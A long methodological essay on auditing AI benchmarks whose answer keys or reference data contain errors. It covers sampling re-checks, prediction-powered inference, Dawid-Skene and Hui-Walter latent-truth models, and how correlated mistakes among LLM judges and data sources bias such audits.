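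On MedAraBench, a medical benchmark, the audit removed 18.2% of the items, and the score of the largest Jais 3 model rose by 13.72 points. The model must therefore have scored about 62 points lower on the removed items than on the whole benchmark. Wrong answer keys would produce this gap, but so would the decision to look for faults only in items that strong models had got wrong. The developers also scored two of the three reviewers, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the cleaned benchmarks. The FDA warns against a standard of comparison that depends on the results of the test under study, because it tends to favour that test.

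### Checking some of the agreements too

The FDA's remedy is to use a checker that is reliable enough to count as the truth, and to check at least some of the cases where the two results agree. For an audit, this means checking all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then extrapolating the sample's results to all the agreements.

In the middle row of the table, the auditor would check all 220 disagreements and, say, 200 of the 780 agreements. About 19 of those 200 would have a wrong label, which scales up to 19 / 200 × 780 ≈ 74. The true accuracy is then (780 − 74 + 75) / 1,000 ≈ 78%, give or take about 3 points, and the label error rate is (75 + 74) / 1,000 ≈ 15%. Skipping the scaling would bring the bias back, because disagreements are over-represented among the checked items.

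Disagreements with the reference differ from model to model, so an auditor who re-checks them to compare several models would have to repeat much of the work for each. A plain random sample from every subgroup can be re-checked once and used for all the models, and is usually the better choice.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) shows that many benchmark items that pass an automated check can still be invalid. The researchers used AI to translate English benchmarks into Indian languages, had a model grade every translation, and corrected and regraded those that failed. About 95% of the translations were eventually accepted. Native speakers then reviewed all the remaining failures and a random 20% of the accepted translations, and judged 26.9% of that accepted sample invalid.

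If that sample is representative, invalid translations among the accepted items made up about 25% of the whole collection, while failures that needed changes made up only about 3%. Reviewing only the failures would have missed roughly nine in ten faults. The researchers put the reviewers' corrections into the released version, but nobody had read the 80% of accepted items outside the random sample, so perhaps a fifth of the collection is still invalid.

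In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026), people reviewed 1,022 automatic scores that had been marked for closer inspection and 300 of the unmarked scores. The reviewers' agreement with the automatic scores varied by language. But the published rates by language cover only the marked scores, so they don't show how reliable the scoring was for each language overall.

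### How many items to check

If the label error rate is e and the auditor wants to know it to within h either way, with 95% confidence, the number of items to check is

n = 1.96² × e × (1 − e) / h²

For a 15% error rate and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025 ≈ 196 items in each subgroup.

| Expected label error rate | Items for ± 5 points | Items for ± 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 203 |
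| 15% | 196 | 545 |
| 30% | 323 | 897 |
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. An auditor with no idea of the error rate can plan for 50%, which requires the most checks, or check 50 items per subgroup first and use the result to decide how many more to check. Small subgroups need fewer checks. If a subgroup has only 500 items, 141 are enough for the 15% case, and with 100 items it is simplest to check them all.

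The number of checks should be about equal across subgroups, even if the subgroups differ in size. Suppose there are 9,000 items about rich countries and 1,000 about poor ones, the label error rate is 15% in both, and the budget allows 400 checks:

| Division of 400 checks | Rich countries | Poor countries | Margin, rich | Margin, poor | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 360 | 40 | ± 3.7 | ± 11.1 | ± 11.7 |
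| Equal | 200 | 200 | ± 4.9 | ± 4.9 | ± 7.0 |

The margin of error depends on how many items people check, and hardly at all on how many items the subgroup contains. The difference between two subgroups can't be more precise than the worse of the two estimates, so having only 40 checks for poor countries makes the comparison imprecise. A proportional design would need about 1,100 checks to match the precision of the equal design. Proportional sampling is better only for estimating the average error rate of the whole benchmark, which is of little use for comparing subgroups. If one subgroup clearly has more errors, it should get somewhat more than an equal share of the checks.

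*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in Southeast Asian languages, used the equal design. Native speakers had to review 90 or 91 translations per language, which would be enough to estimate a 15% error rate to within about 7 points. They could review more, but the extra rows didn't count towards the result, which is sensible because people don't choose extra rows at random.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, a study of Icelandic test sets, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) instead checked 10% of each set, up to 250 items. Their sample from the Icelandic version of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, was therefore 28 questions, and they found fewer than 10% of these fully valid. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to show that this test set is bad but too large to compare it with another bad one.

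### Combining checked and unchecked items

The simplest way to use the checked sample is to score the model on the checked answers alone. This needs no assumption about whether the model repeats the reference's mistakes, but it ignores the unchecked items. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, also uses the unchecked items to make the estimate more precise. It combines a small number of trustworthy but labor-intensive scores with many doubtful scores that are easy to get. In an audit, the doubtful score is whether the model matches the reference.

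Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no questions about poor countries and people check 200 of them:

1. Score the model on the 800 unchecked questions against the reference. It matches 78% of the labels.
2. Score it on the 200 checked questions against the reference. It matches 148 labels, or 74%.
3. Score it on the same 200 questions against the checked answers. It is right on 172, or 86%.
4. The checked questions seem to be slightly harder for the model than the rest, by 78 − 74 = 4 points. Its accuracy on all the questions is therefore probably a little above 86%.
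5. Add part of those 4 points. With a weight of 0.37, the estimate is 86 + 0.37 × 4 ≈ 87.5%.

The general formula is

estimate = checked score + w × (reference score on unchecked items − reference score on checked items)

The checked items are a random draw, so the difference in brackets averages to zero and can't bias the result. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that this holds for any fixed weight w, however bad the cheap scores are.

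The best weight depends on how closely the two scores follow each other:

w = covariance of the two scores / [(1 + checked / unchecked) × variance of the reference score]

In the example, the model is right by both measures on 145 of the 200 checked questions (72.5%). The covariance is 0.725 − 0.86 × 0.74 = 0.089 and the variance is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, so w is 0.089 / (1.25 × 0.192) ≈ 0.37. A fixed weight of 1 can widen the margin. If the model is 90% accurate and 15% of the labels are wrong, the margin would be ± 5.9 points, compared with ± 4.2 for the checked items alone.

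Gao and colleagues also derive how much checking the method saves. With many unchecked items and the best weight, the share of checks saved equals the square of the correlation between the two scores. For a model that is 90% accurate and makes mistakes unrelated to the label's, 200 checks out of 1,000 items would give these margins:

| | 2% label error | 15% label error |
|---|---|---|
| Checked items only | ± 4.2 points | ± 4.2 points |
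| Checked and unchecked items combined | ± 2.5 points | ± 3.7 points |
| Largest possible saving in checks | 81% | 26% |

The method helps least where the reference is worst, which is usually the subgroup of most concern in the audit. A weak reference carries little information, so more items need to be checked there. The combined estimate is still more precise than the correction formula for yes/no questions. The formula's margin of error is about 6 points when label error is 15% and is estimated from the same 200 checks.

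To estimate a disparity, the auditor applies the method to each subgroup separately and subtracts one estimate from the other. With the margins in the table, the difference would have a margin of about 4.5 points.

In most published uses, a language model grades answers to give the cheap score, and a person gives the expensive one. Gao and colleagues list work from 2025 and 2026 that estimates a single model's average quality or how often one model's answer beats another's. Their own paper estimates the difference in quality between two machine translation systems and tests the method on six datasets from an annual translation competition. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) uses related methods for evaluation on a budget. The idea is much older. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) cites work that identifies it with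 the difference estimator, a standard tool in survey statistics.

An auditor should be careful with designs that choose items based on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of this work assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier answers, and develops a version for rankings where the plan does depend on them. If an auditor starts with 50 checks per subgroup and then adds more, it is safer to draw the added items at random too.

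### What re-checks of text benchmarks have found

Researchers found errors in the best-known benchmarks before they looked closely at translations. *Jais 3* cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in the English MMLU contain errors. Re-checks in other languages have often found higher error rates, which vary widely between languages.

FLORES is a set of English sentences with translations into more than 200 languages, which developers use to score machine translation. Its makers reviewed the translations before release, but *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024) reports that native speakers still found many mistakes when they rechecked the translations into those four languages. In Hausa, for example, the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood was translated literally as a phrase about planned parents.

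| Test set | Who checked | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES, Hausa, first part | Native speakers | 63.4% |
| FLORES, Hausa, second part | Native speakers | 6.9% |
| FLORES, isiZulu, both parts | Native speakers | 19.1% and 22.3% |
| FLORES, Northern Sotho, both parts | Native speakers | 6.7% and 6.1% |
| Indian-language translations, Tamil | Native speakers | 53.4% |
| Indian-language translations, Urdu | Native speakers | 50.8% |
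| Indian-language translations, Nepali | Native speakers | 4.1% |
| Arabic medical questions | Three AI models | 18.2% |
| Arabic school and university exams | Three AI models | 5.3% |
| Arabic culture questions | Three AI models | 2.1% |
| Icelandic science questions, one machine translation | Three linguists | 37% |
| Icelandic science questions, another machine translation | Three linguists | 7% |

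The rows aren't comparable because each team defined a fault differently. The FLORES figures count sentences that needed any correction, the Icelandic ones only severe faults, and the Arabic ones only faults that all three models considered serious. The threshold can also shift within one project. The figures for the two parts of the Hausa set differ by a factor of nine, but reviewers changed about a quarter of the words in the sentences they corrected in the first part and about half in the second, so they may have let small mistakes pass in the second part. To avoid this, an auditor can give each checker a random mix of items from the whole set and include some of the same items for everyone.

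The way a test set was made strongly affects its quality, but neither human translation nor original writing in the language guarantees a good one. Ingimundarson and colleagues found no valid examples in their sample of a machine-translated Icelandic test of everyday reasoning, and no severely flawed ones in a set that people had translated and adapted. But the Icelandic version of a reading test that supposedly involved no machine translation renders the correct answer "Turkey", the country, as the word for the bird. In an Indian-language test of instruction following, the questions written by native authors had substantially more flagged faults than the translated ones.

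Translation can also make a correct answer key wrong, as it did in the German version of MGSM. The Arabic audit found another case, a school problem that asks how many letters a girl writes in total when she writes out the alphabet repeatedly. The key is 130, which is right for five copies of the English alphabet, but five copies of the Arabic alphabet have 140 letters.

Faults in a text are different from wrong labels, because a model can often guess what a clumsy sentence means. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* measured how such faults affect accuracy on translations into European languages. GPT-5.2 flagged at least one translation error in about 63% of the translated observations, and such an error was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 7 points. The overall loss was therefore about 4 points. Using 63% as the label error rate in a correction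 formula would give a meaningless result.

The same study is a reason not to leave the checking to a language model. Professional translators marked the errors in 225 translated items, and GPT-5.2, the best of the automatic checkers, found 44% of those errors. Its agreement with the translators, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. An automatic check can therefore make one language's test set look cleaner than another's just because the checker is worse at that language.

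Some faults are in the scoring program rather than the text. One program meant to count letters in Indian-language answers replaced every letter outside the basic Latin alphabet with a random Latin one, then returned a normal-looking score. Checkers who read only the questions and the answer key would miss this, so for some items they should first check the label blind, then compare the final score with the model's reply.

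In benchmarks for African languages, errors can come from the original question set. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tests how wording affects models' answers in six African languages, using exam questions from an existing benchmark. Reviewers checked the wording the researchers added but not the benchmark's answer key. All six versions share the same 100 questions, so a wrong answer in the original key would count against a model in every language. That error would largely cancel out in a comparison of the six languages, but an error in only one translation would not.

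### Better sources for country statistics

For a country statistic, a better source is one that measured the quantity more directly or more recently, without relying on the data behind the reference. A new census can check a population projection, as Paraguay's did. A new household survey can check a poverty rate projected from GDP, as in Nigeria, provided it doesn't sample from the same outdated list of neighbourhoods.

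When the references are numerical, each check gives the size of the reference error. The auditor can then calculate the mean squared reference error in each subgroup and the mean product of the reference error and the model's error, which are the two unknown terms in the squared gap. Small samples again make these estimates imprecise. If the reference errors are normally distributed around zero, an estimated RMS error of 20% has an uncertainty range of about 18% to 22% with 196 checks, but about 14% to 26% with 25 checks, one for each low-income country.

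A census also needs checking, usually with a post-enumeration survey, an independent sample survey carried out immediately after the census. According to South Africa's statistical office (Stats SA, 2023), the survey measures how many people the census missed or counted twice and how accurately it recorded their characteristics, and it provides a basis for adjusting the count.

South Africa's 2022 census shows that the better source can be in dispute. The official population for February 2022, as quoted in UCT Libraries' *Census 2022* (2023), is 62.0 million. The census missed 31% of the population, so about 19 million of that total come from an adjustment based on the post-enumeration survey. The demographer Tom Moultrie, quoted in GroundUp's *"Implausible" 2022 census cost R4-billion*, calls this the highest undercount in United Nations records among censuses that estimated theirs. He suspects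 that the survey was too small, and co-wrote a report that describes the results as "incoherent and implausible". Stats SA's *Statistics South Africa Responds to Concerns over Census Data Quality* (2024) rejects such criticism as unfounded and misleading.

If the true undercount were 27% instead of 31%, the population would be about 58.6 million, or 5% lower. That difference is negligible for a model that is typically off by 20%, but not for one that is off by 3%. For the more accurate model, the auditor can score the item against both figures and report both results.

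For many items, no better source exists. Dropping them from the sample would be a mistake, because countries that can afford a new census or survey probably already had better figures. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. According to *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, researchers who know the truth only for a small and possibly unrepresentative group must adjust for that. An auditor can at least count the items that can't be checked. If 116 of 196 sampled items could be checked and 17 were wrong, the error rate is 15% among the checked items. Among all 196, it could be from 9%, if every unchecked label is right, to 49%, if every one is wrong.

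If most of a subgroup's items can't be checked, the auditor can pay for new data on a few of them or fall back on the published figure as the target. The FDA similarly recommends reporting only agreement when a new medical test can be compared only with an imperfect one.

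## Inferring the truth from several imperfect sources

Re-checking needs a source that is clearly better than the reference. Often an auditor has only several sources of similar quality, such as three databases that disagree about which countries guarantee paid maternity leave by law. Latent-truth models are statistical methods for this case. They estimate the unknown true answer together with each source's error rates, using the pattern of agreement among the sources. The methods here do this for answers that fall into categories, such as yes and no, and the three-source formulas do it for numbers.

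### The Dawid-Skene model

Most of these methods descend from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to know how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true answer. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out its assumptions:

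- Each item has one true answer, which nobody observes.
- Each source has a confusion matrix, a table of how often it reports each answer for each true answer.
- Once we know the true answer, the sources' errors are independent. If the truth is yes and one source wrongly reports no, the other sources are no more likely to report no than usual.

A confusion matrix for one of the maternity-leave databases might look like this:

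| True answer | Database reports yes | Database reports no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 95% | 5% |
| No | 20% | 80% |

This database rarely misses a real guarantee but often lists one that doesn't exist. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference.

### Three agreement rates, three accuracies

Agreement between sources can reveal their accuracy even when nobody knows the true answers. Suppose that sources A, B and C answer the same yes/no questions, that half of the true answers are yes, and that each source is right as often on questions whose true answer is yes as on those whose true answer is no. The auditor sees only that A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%.

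Call 2 × accuracy − 1 a source's skill. It is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a coin flip. Two sources agree if both are right or both are wrong, so with independent errors

2 × agreement − 1 = skill of one source × skill of the other

The three agreement rates give products of 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. To isolate A, multiply the two products that include it, divide by the one that doesn't, and take the square root:

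skill of A = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

That is an accuracy of 90%. The same steps give B a skill of 0.6 (80% accuracy) and C a skill of 0.4 (70% accuracy).

*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this formula to rate noisy labelling sources. It also derives an upper bound on the sampling error that grows with the fifth power of 1/skill for the weakest source, so a near-random source can make the estimate very inaccurate. Even in this example, with 1,000 items, the 95% margin for A's accuracy is about ±4.9 points. An auditor could estimate A's accuracy equally well from just 145 of those items if their true answers were known.

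### The fitting loop

The square-root formula depends on the example's symmetry. In general the auditor has to estimate a full confusion matrix for each source and the share of items with each true answer. Dawid and Skene's procedure, called expectation-maximisation or EM, alternates between guessing the answers and guessing the error rates:

1. Give every item the answer that most sources report.
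2. Treat those answers as true. For each source, count how often it reported each answer among the items with each true answer. This gives its confusion matrix. Count the share of items with each true answer as well.
3. Go back to the items. For each possible answer, multiply its share among all items by the probability that each source would report what it did if that answer were true. Divide by the total over all possible answers, which gives a probability for each answer.
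4. Repeat step 2 with these probabilities as weights, so that an item with a 70% chance of being yes counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no. Then repeat step 3, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

In the example, the majority is a bad guide to the sources' accuracy because each source has a vote in it. Comparing C with the majority gives 77% instead of 70%. The loop gradually removes this error:

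| Estimated accuracy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the majority vote | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After 1 round | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After 5 rounds | 88.6% | 81.0% | 70.4% |
| At the end | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Dawid and Skene's procedure, which they called "slow but sure", takes about 25 rounds to get within a tenth of a point of the final values.

The probabilities for individual items change too:

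| Source that disagrees with the other two | Share of items | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Chance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| A | 11% | 70% | 51% |
| B | 15% | 83% | 84% |
| C | 23% | 93% | 94% |

If B and C outvote A, their answer is only slightly more likely to be right than A's, because A alone is nearly as reliable as the other two together. The majority is the better guess in every row, so the fitted answers match the majority's and are right 90.2% of the time, barely more often than A. The loop helps an auditor mainly by estimating the error rates, which the correction formulas need, and a probability for each item.

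The loop can also settle on a poor solution. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, note that the quality of the loop's solution is hard to characterise in general. It is therefore worth running the loop from several starting points and keeping the solution that makes the observed data most probable.

### One set of error rates for every subgroup

The standard loop estimates one confusion matrix per source, which assumes that each source is equally accurate everywhere. That assumption is in doubt in an audit of rich and poor countries.

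Suppose that three databases are each 95% accurate for rich countries and 75% accurate for poor ones, with equal numbers of items in both groups. A single fit to all items gives an estimated accuracy of 86% for each database. Suppose also that a language model is right 90% of the time in both groups and that its mistakes are unrelated to the databases'. Its score against any one database is then 86% for rich countries and 70% for poor ones.

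| | Rich countries | Poor countries | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Score against the database | 86% | 70% | 16 points |
| Score corrected with one shared error rate | 99.5% | 77.5% | 22 points |
| Score corrected with separate error rates | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The shared correction always makes the false disparity larger, because dividing both scores by the same 1 − 2e multiplies the difference between them. An auditor who can't estimate error rates by subgroup is better off leaving the scores uncorrected and saying so.

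### Two sources and two populations

An auditor with only two sources might consider a design from medicine. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests without knowing who is ill, by giving both tests to people from two populations with different rates of the disease.

Each person has one of four results: positive on both tests, positive on the first only, positive on the second only, or negative on both. The four shares add up to 100%, so three of them are free to vary, and two populations give six free proportions. The six unknowns are the share of ill people in each population and, for each test, the probability of detecting an ill person and of clearing a healthy one. Each free proportion gives one equation, and six equations can determine six unknowns.

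Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first population and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. A separate study of 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis had found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method worked well in this case.

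The number of unknowns matches the number of proportions only if each test has the same error rates in both populations. Otherwise there are ten unknowns and still six proportions. Equal error rates are a reasonable assumption for a skin test in some settings, though Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, stress that even a medical test's accuracy depends on the population. The assumption is a bad one for national statistics, since a database's accuracy depends on each country's records.

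The design also gives no warning when the assumption is false. Suppose that the reference correctly reports 95% of true yes answers for rich countries but only 75% for poor ones, while the other error rates are the same in both groups. With unlimited data, the Hui-Walter equations would give these results:

| Quantity | True value, rich | True value, poor | Hui-Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
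| True yes answers that the reference gets right | 95% | 75% | 99% for both |
| True no answers that the reference gets right | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| True yes answers that the second source gets right | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| True no answers that the second source gets right | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Items whose true answer is yes | 80% | 40% | 77% and 30% |

The estimates reproduce all six proportions exactly, yet they overstate the reference's accuracy in both groups and attribute to the second source errors it doesn't make. Branscum, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *On the Interpretation of Test Sensitivity in the Two-Test Two-Population Problem*, found the same pattern in simulations. When both tests gave some false positives, the estimated detection rate was either above both true rates or below both. It was a weighted average of the true rates only if one test never gave a false positive.

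Earlier simulations in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) showed that estimates leaned towards the population with more disease, which in an audit would be the group with more true yes answers. Lewis and Torgerson add that the design performs very badly if the two populations have similar shares of true cases. It therefore needs groups with different shares of true yes answers but the same data quality, and rich and poor countries usually differ in both.

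### Three sources within each subgroup

With a third source, an auditor can fit each subgroup separately instead of assuming that error rates are equal across subgroups. Three yes/no sources can produce eight patterns of answers, which gives seven free proportions. There are also seven unknowns, the share of true yes answers and two error rates for each source.

| Design | Free proportions | Unknowns if error rates are the same in every group | Unknowns if each group has its own |
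|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sources, 1 group | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 sources, 2 groups | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 sources, 1 group | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 sources, 2 groups | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 sources, 2 groups | 30 | 10 | 18 |

With only two sources, adding more groups does not help if each group has its own error rates, because every new group adds three observed proportions and five unknowns. With three sources and two groups, the auditor can fit one model with shared error rates and another with separate rates for each group. If the shared-rate model fits much worse, the sources' accuracy probably differs between the groups.

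Fairness research already uses separate error rates for each group. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) defines each annotator's confusion probabilities by the true answer and the item's group.

Estimates can be imprecise even when there are enough equations to solve for them, especially for the group with the worst data. In the example with databases that are 95% accurate for rich countries and 75% for poor ones, 500 items per group would give margins of about ±2 points for the rich group and ±7 for the poor one, even under the simplifying assumption that yes and no errors are equally common.

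*Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* describes why pooling data across groups is tempting in a planned trial of a tuberculosis test for vaccinated cattle. Assuming that the test works equally well in vaccinated and unvaccinated animals would cut the required sample from about 80,000 to about 40,000. If the assumption were false, the smaller sample would not be justified, and the pooled estimate would be too high for one group and too low for the other.

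### Partial pooling for small subgroups

Between a single fit and entirely separate fits there is a compromise called partial pooling. Each subgroup has its own error rate, but the method assumes that these rates scatter around a common average, and pulls each estimate towards that average by an amount that depends on how uncertain it is. The weight on the subgroup's own estimate is roughly

weight = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

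where the spread is how much true error rates typically differ between subgroups. Suppose that the average error rate is 10%, the spread is 8 points, and a fit to one subgroup gives 25%. If the standard error of that estimate is 4 points, its weight is 0.8 and the pooled estimate is 22%. If the standard error is 16 points, the weight is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 13%.

Researchers usually pool across raters rather than subgroups. In *TrueLabel + Confusions*, Liu and Wang (2012) simulated three judges sorting items into three categories. With 2,000 or 3,000 items, the ordinary Dawid-Skene fit recovered the true labels slightly better than a partially pooled one. With fewer items, the ordinary fit's accuracy fell quickly, while the pooled fit's stayed above 90%. Some of this gain should carry over to small subgroups.

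Partial pooling can distort an audit of disparities, though. If the true reference error rate in the small subgroup is 25%, using the pooled estimate of 13% leaves about half of the reference error uncorrected and makes the model look worse for that subgroup than it is. It is safer to pool a subgroup with others of the same data-quality rating than with all countries, and to report the unpooled estimate too. Partial pooling also needs more than a handful of groups, since two are too few to estimate how much error rates typically vary.

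Software defaults can have a similar effect. The R package by Pullin and colleagues starts with a weak prior, equivalent to about eight earlier ratings for each possible true answer, 60% of them correct. If a source is right on 11 of 12 items in a small subgroup, this default lowers its estimated accuracy from 92% to 79%, even if the true answers are known. If the source is right on 110 of 120 items, the estimate falls only to 90%. An auditor who keeps the default would make references look worse for small subgroups just because those subgroups are small.

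### Sources that share mistakes

All of these methods rely on independent errors. As with numbers, the assumption fails when one agency republishes another's data or when a language model has learned the reference. The size of the damage is easy to see in the three-source example. Suppose that B and C share some mistakes, with a correlation of 0.22 between their errors, so that they agree on 70% of items instead of 62%:

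| Source | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 76% |

The best source now appears worse than B. If B is the reference and C is the language model under audit, both look better than they are. If the model has learned the reference's mistakes only for poor countries, the accuracy of both is overestimated only for those countries.

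As with numbers, sources copied from the same database look perfectly accurate. If B and C both copy a database that is 70% accurate, the formula gives each an accuracy of 100% and gives A, which is 90% accurate, only 66%.

With three sources, the model's fit gives no sign that anything is wrong, because seven unknowns can usually match seven proportions exactly. An auditor can add a term for the errors that one pair of sources shares, but Lewis and Torgerson point out that each such term requires another proportion, and three sources in one group have none to spare. Four sources have six to spare, but the auditor must still assume that some pairs are independent. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* concludes that if a model drops the independence assumption altogether, adding tests or populations can't make its estimates unique.

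Language models seem to share a lot of mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared the answers with the majority among 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

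effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding models with the same average correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with about 94% if they had voted independently. Across four datasets, Dawid-Skene and a weighted vote recovered at most 11% of this gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes.

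Some sentence pairs are hard for everyone, which could explain some of the correlation, but most of the shortfall remained when Kohli's simulation of independent votes accounted for how much the human annotators disagreed on each item. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones will make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may still overlap. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists lasting reasons for this, including shared training text, similar architectures and reused prompts.

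A latent-truth model can still be better than no model when the sources' errors are somewhat dependent. The simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. That finding is about the accuracy of individual tests, though. A comparison between subgroups can go wrong even if each estimate improves, because the remaining bias may be larger in one group than in the other.

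### Finding out which sources depend on each other

Statisticians often start by fitting a model that assumes the sources err independently, then look for pairs that agree more than it predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, evaluated this approach on about half a million simulated datasets with four tests, in which tests 1 and 2 shared errors on ill people. The most common check, a plot of unexplained correlations, flagged the correct pair in 12% of cases and the unrelated pair, tests 3 and 4, in 65%. The model overestimated how often tests 1 and 2 detected illness by a median of 9 percentage points.

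The skill products probably explain this strange result. Add a source D that is 85% accurate, with a skill of 0.7, to sources A, B and C. There are three ways to split four sources into two pairs. If all errors are independent, multiplying the products of the two pairs always gives the same number:

| Split | Independent errors | B and C share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 0.48 × 0.28 = 0.134 | 0.134 |
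| A with C, B with D | 0.32 × 0.42 = 0.134 | 0.134 |
| A with D, B with C | 0.56 × 0.24 = 0.134 | 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.224 |

The third split shows that some pair agrees too much, but the same number would result if A and D, rather than B and C, shared mistakes. The agreement rates of four sources can't identify which pair shares mistakes.

A fifth source can show whether it is B and C or A and D that share mistakes. If it is B and C, every split that pairs B with C will be off, while splits that pair A with D will look normal unless they also pair B with C. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, score each pair by adding up the mismatches over all choices of two other sources, then group together sources whose pairs have high scores. In a contest to detect genetic mutations, with more than 100 programs and over 100,000 items, the dependencies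 they detected resembled those they later measured with the true labels.

Few audits have even five sources for each country, so asking the producers where their data came from will usually be more useful than a statistical test. If two databases rely on the same survey, the auditor should count them as one source.

### Swapped labels and a mistaken majority

Agreement rates alone can't show whether sources are mostly right or mostly wrong. Sources that are 10%, 20% and 30% accurate agree as often as sources that are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question match. Hui and Walter found the same ambiguity in their design, where every solution has a second version with ill and healthy people swapped. The usual remedy is to assume that the sources are better than chance. *Embroid* (2023) shows that this assumption is enough to make the accuracies unique in the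 three-source formula.

If an auditor fits each subgroup separately, the labels can swap in one group and not the other. The reference would then appear to be 90% accurate for rich countries and 10% accurate for poor ones. That error is easy to spot, but a swap that makes a 55% accurate source look 45% accurate isn't, so the better-than-chance condition should apply within every subgroup. With more than two categories, the labels can be reordered in any way. Ibrahim and colleagues need an extra step to line up the labels of different sources.

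A harder problem arises if most sources are wrong about the same minority of items. Suppose two databases still list a group of countries under their old maternity laws, while a third has the new ones. If each database is 95% accurate overall, the fit gives the outdated answer a probability of about 95% wherever the first two agree against the third. Fitting that group of countries separately doesn't help, because the two outdated databases agree and the fit treats their shared answer as the truth.

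The method cannot identify the lone source as correct without outside information, such as a prior assumption that the third database is more accurate for those countries. Lewis and Torgerson insist that any such assumption needs solid justification, because it may strongly influence the results.

### Ordered ratings and AGORA

Many answers have an order, such as ratings from 1 to 5. Dawid-Skene ignores the order and estimates a separate probability for every combination of true and reported rating, so a five-point scale requires 20 free probabilities per source.

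Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, proposes a more economical method for panels of language models that grade other systems' output. AGORA assumes that each item has a hidden quality θ on a continuous scale, and that the probability of a judge giving a rating of at least k is

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(α × θ − β_k)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The judge's reliability α measures how strongly its ratings respond to quality, and the thresholds β_k measure how strict it is. A judge that rates at random has an α near zero and hardly affects the result. On a five-point scale there are five parameters per judge. AGORA fits them with an EM loop and also lets ratings on one dimension, such as coherence, inform the estimate on a related one, such as relevance.

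Ahn tested the method on 100 random panels of five models, drawn from ten. The table shows the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order:

| Test set | Items | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 50 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| News summaries | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Dialogue responses | 50 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
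| Dialogue responses | 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Translations | 50 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| Translations | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

AGORA narrowly beats the other methods in every row. Dawid-Skene beats the plain average on the full sets but does worse on every set of 50 items, so an auditor working with small subgroups may get better results from the plain average.

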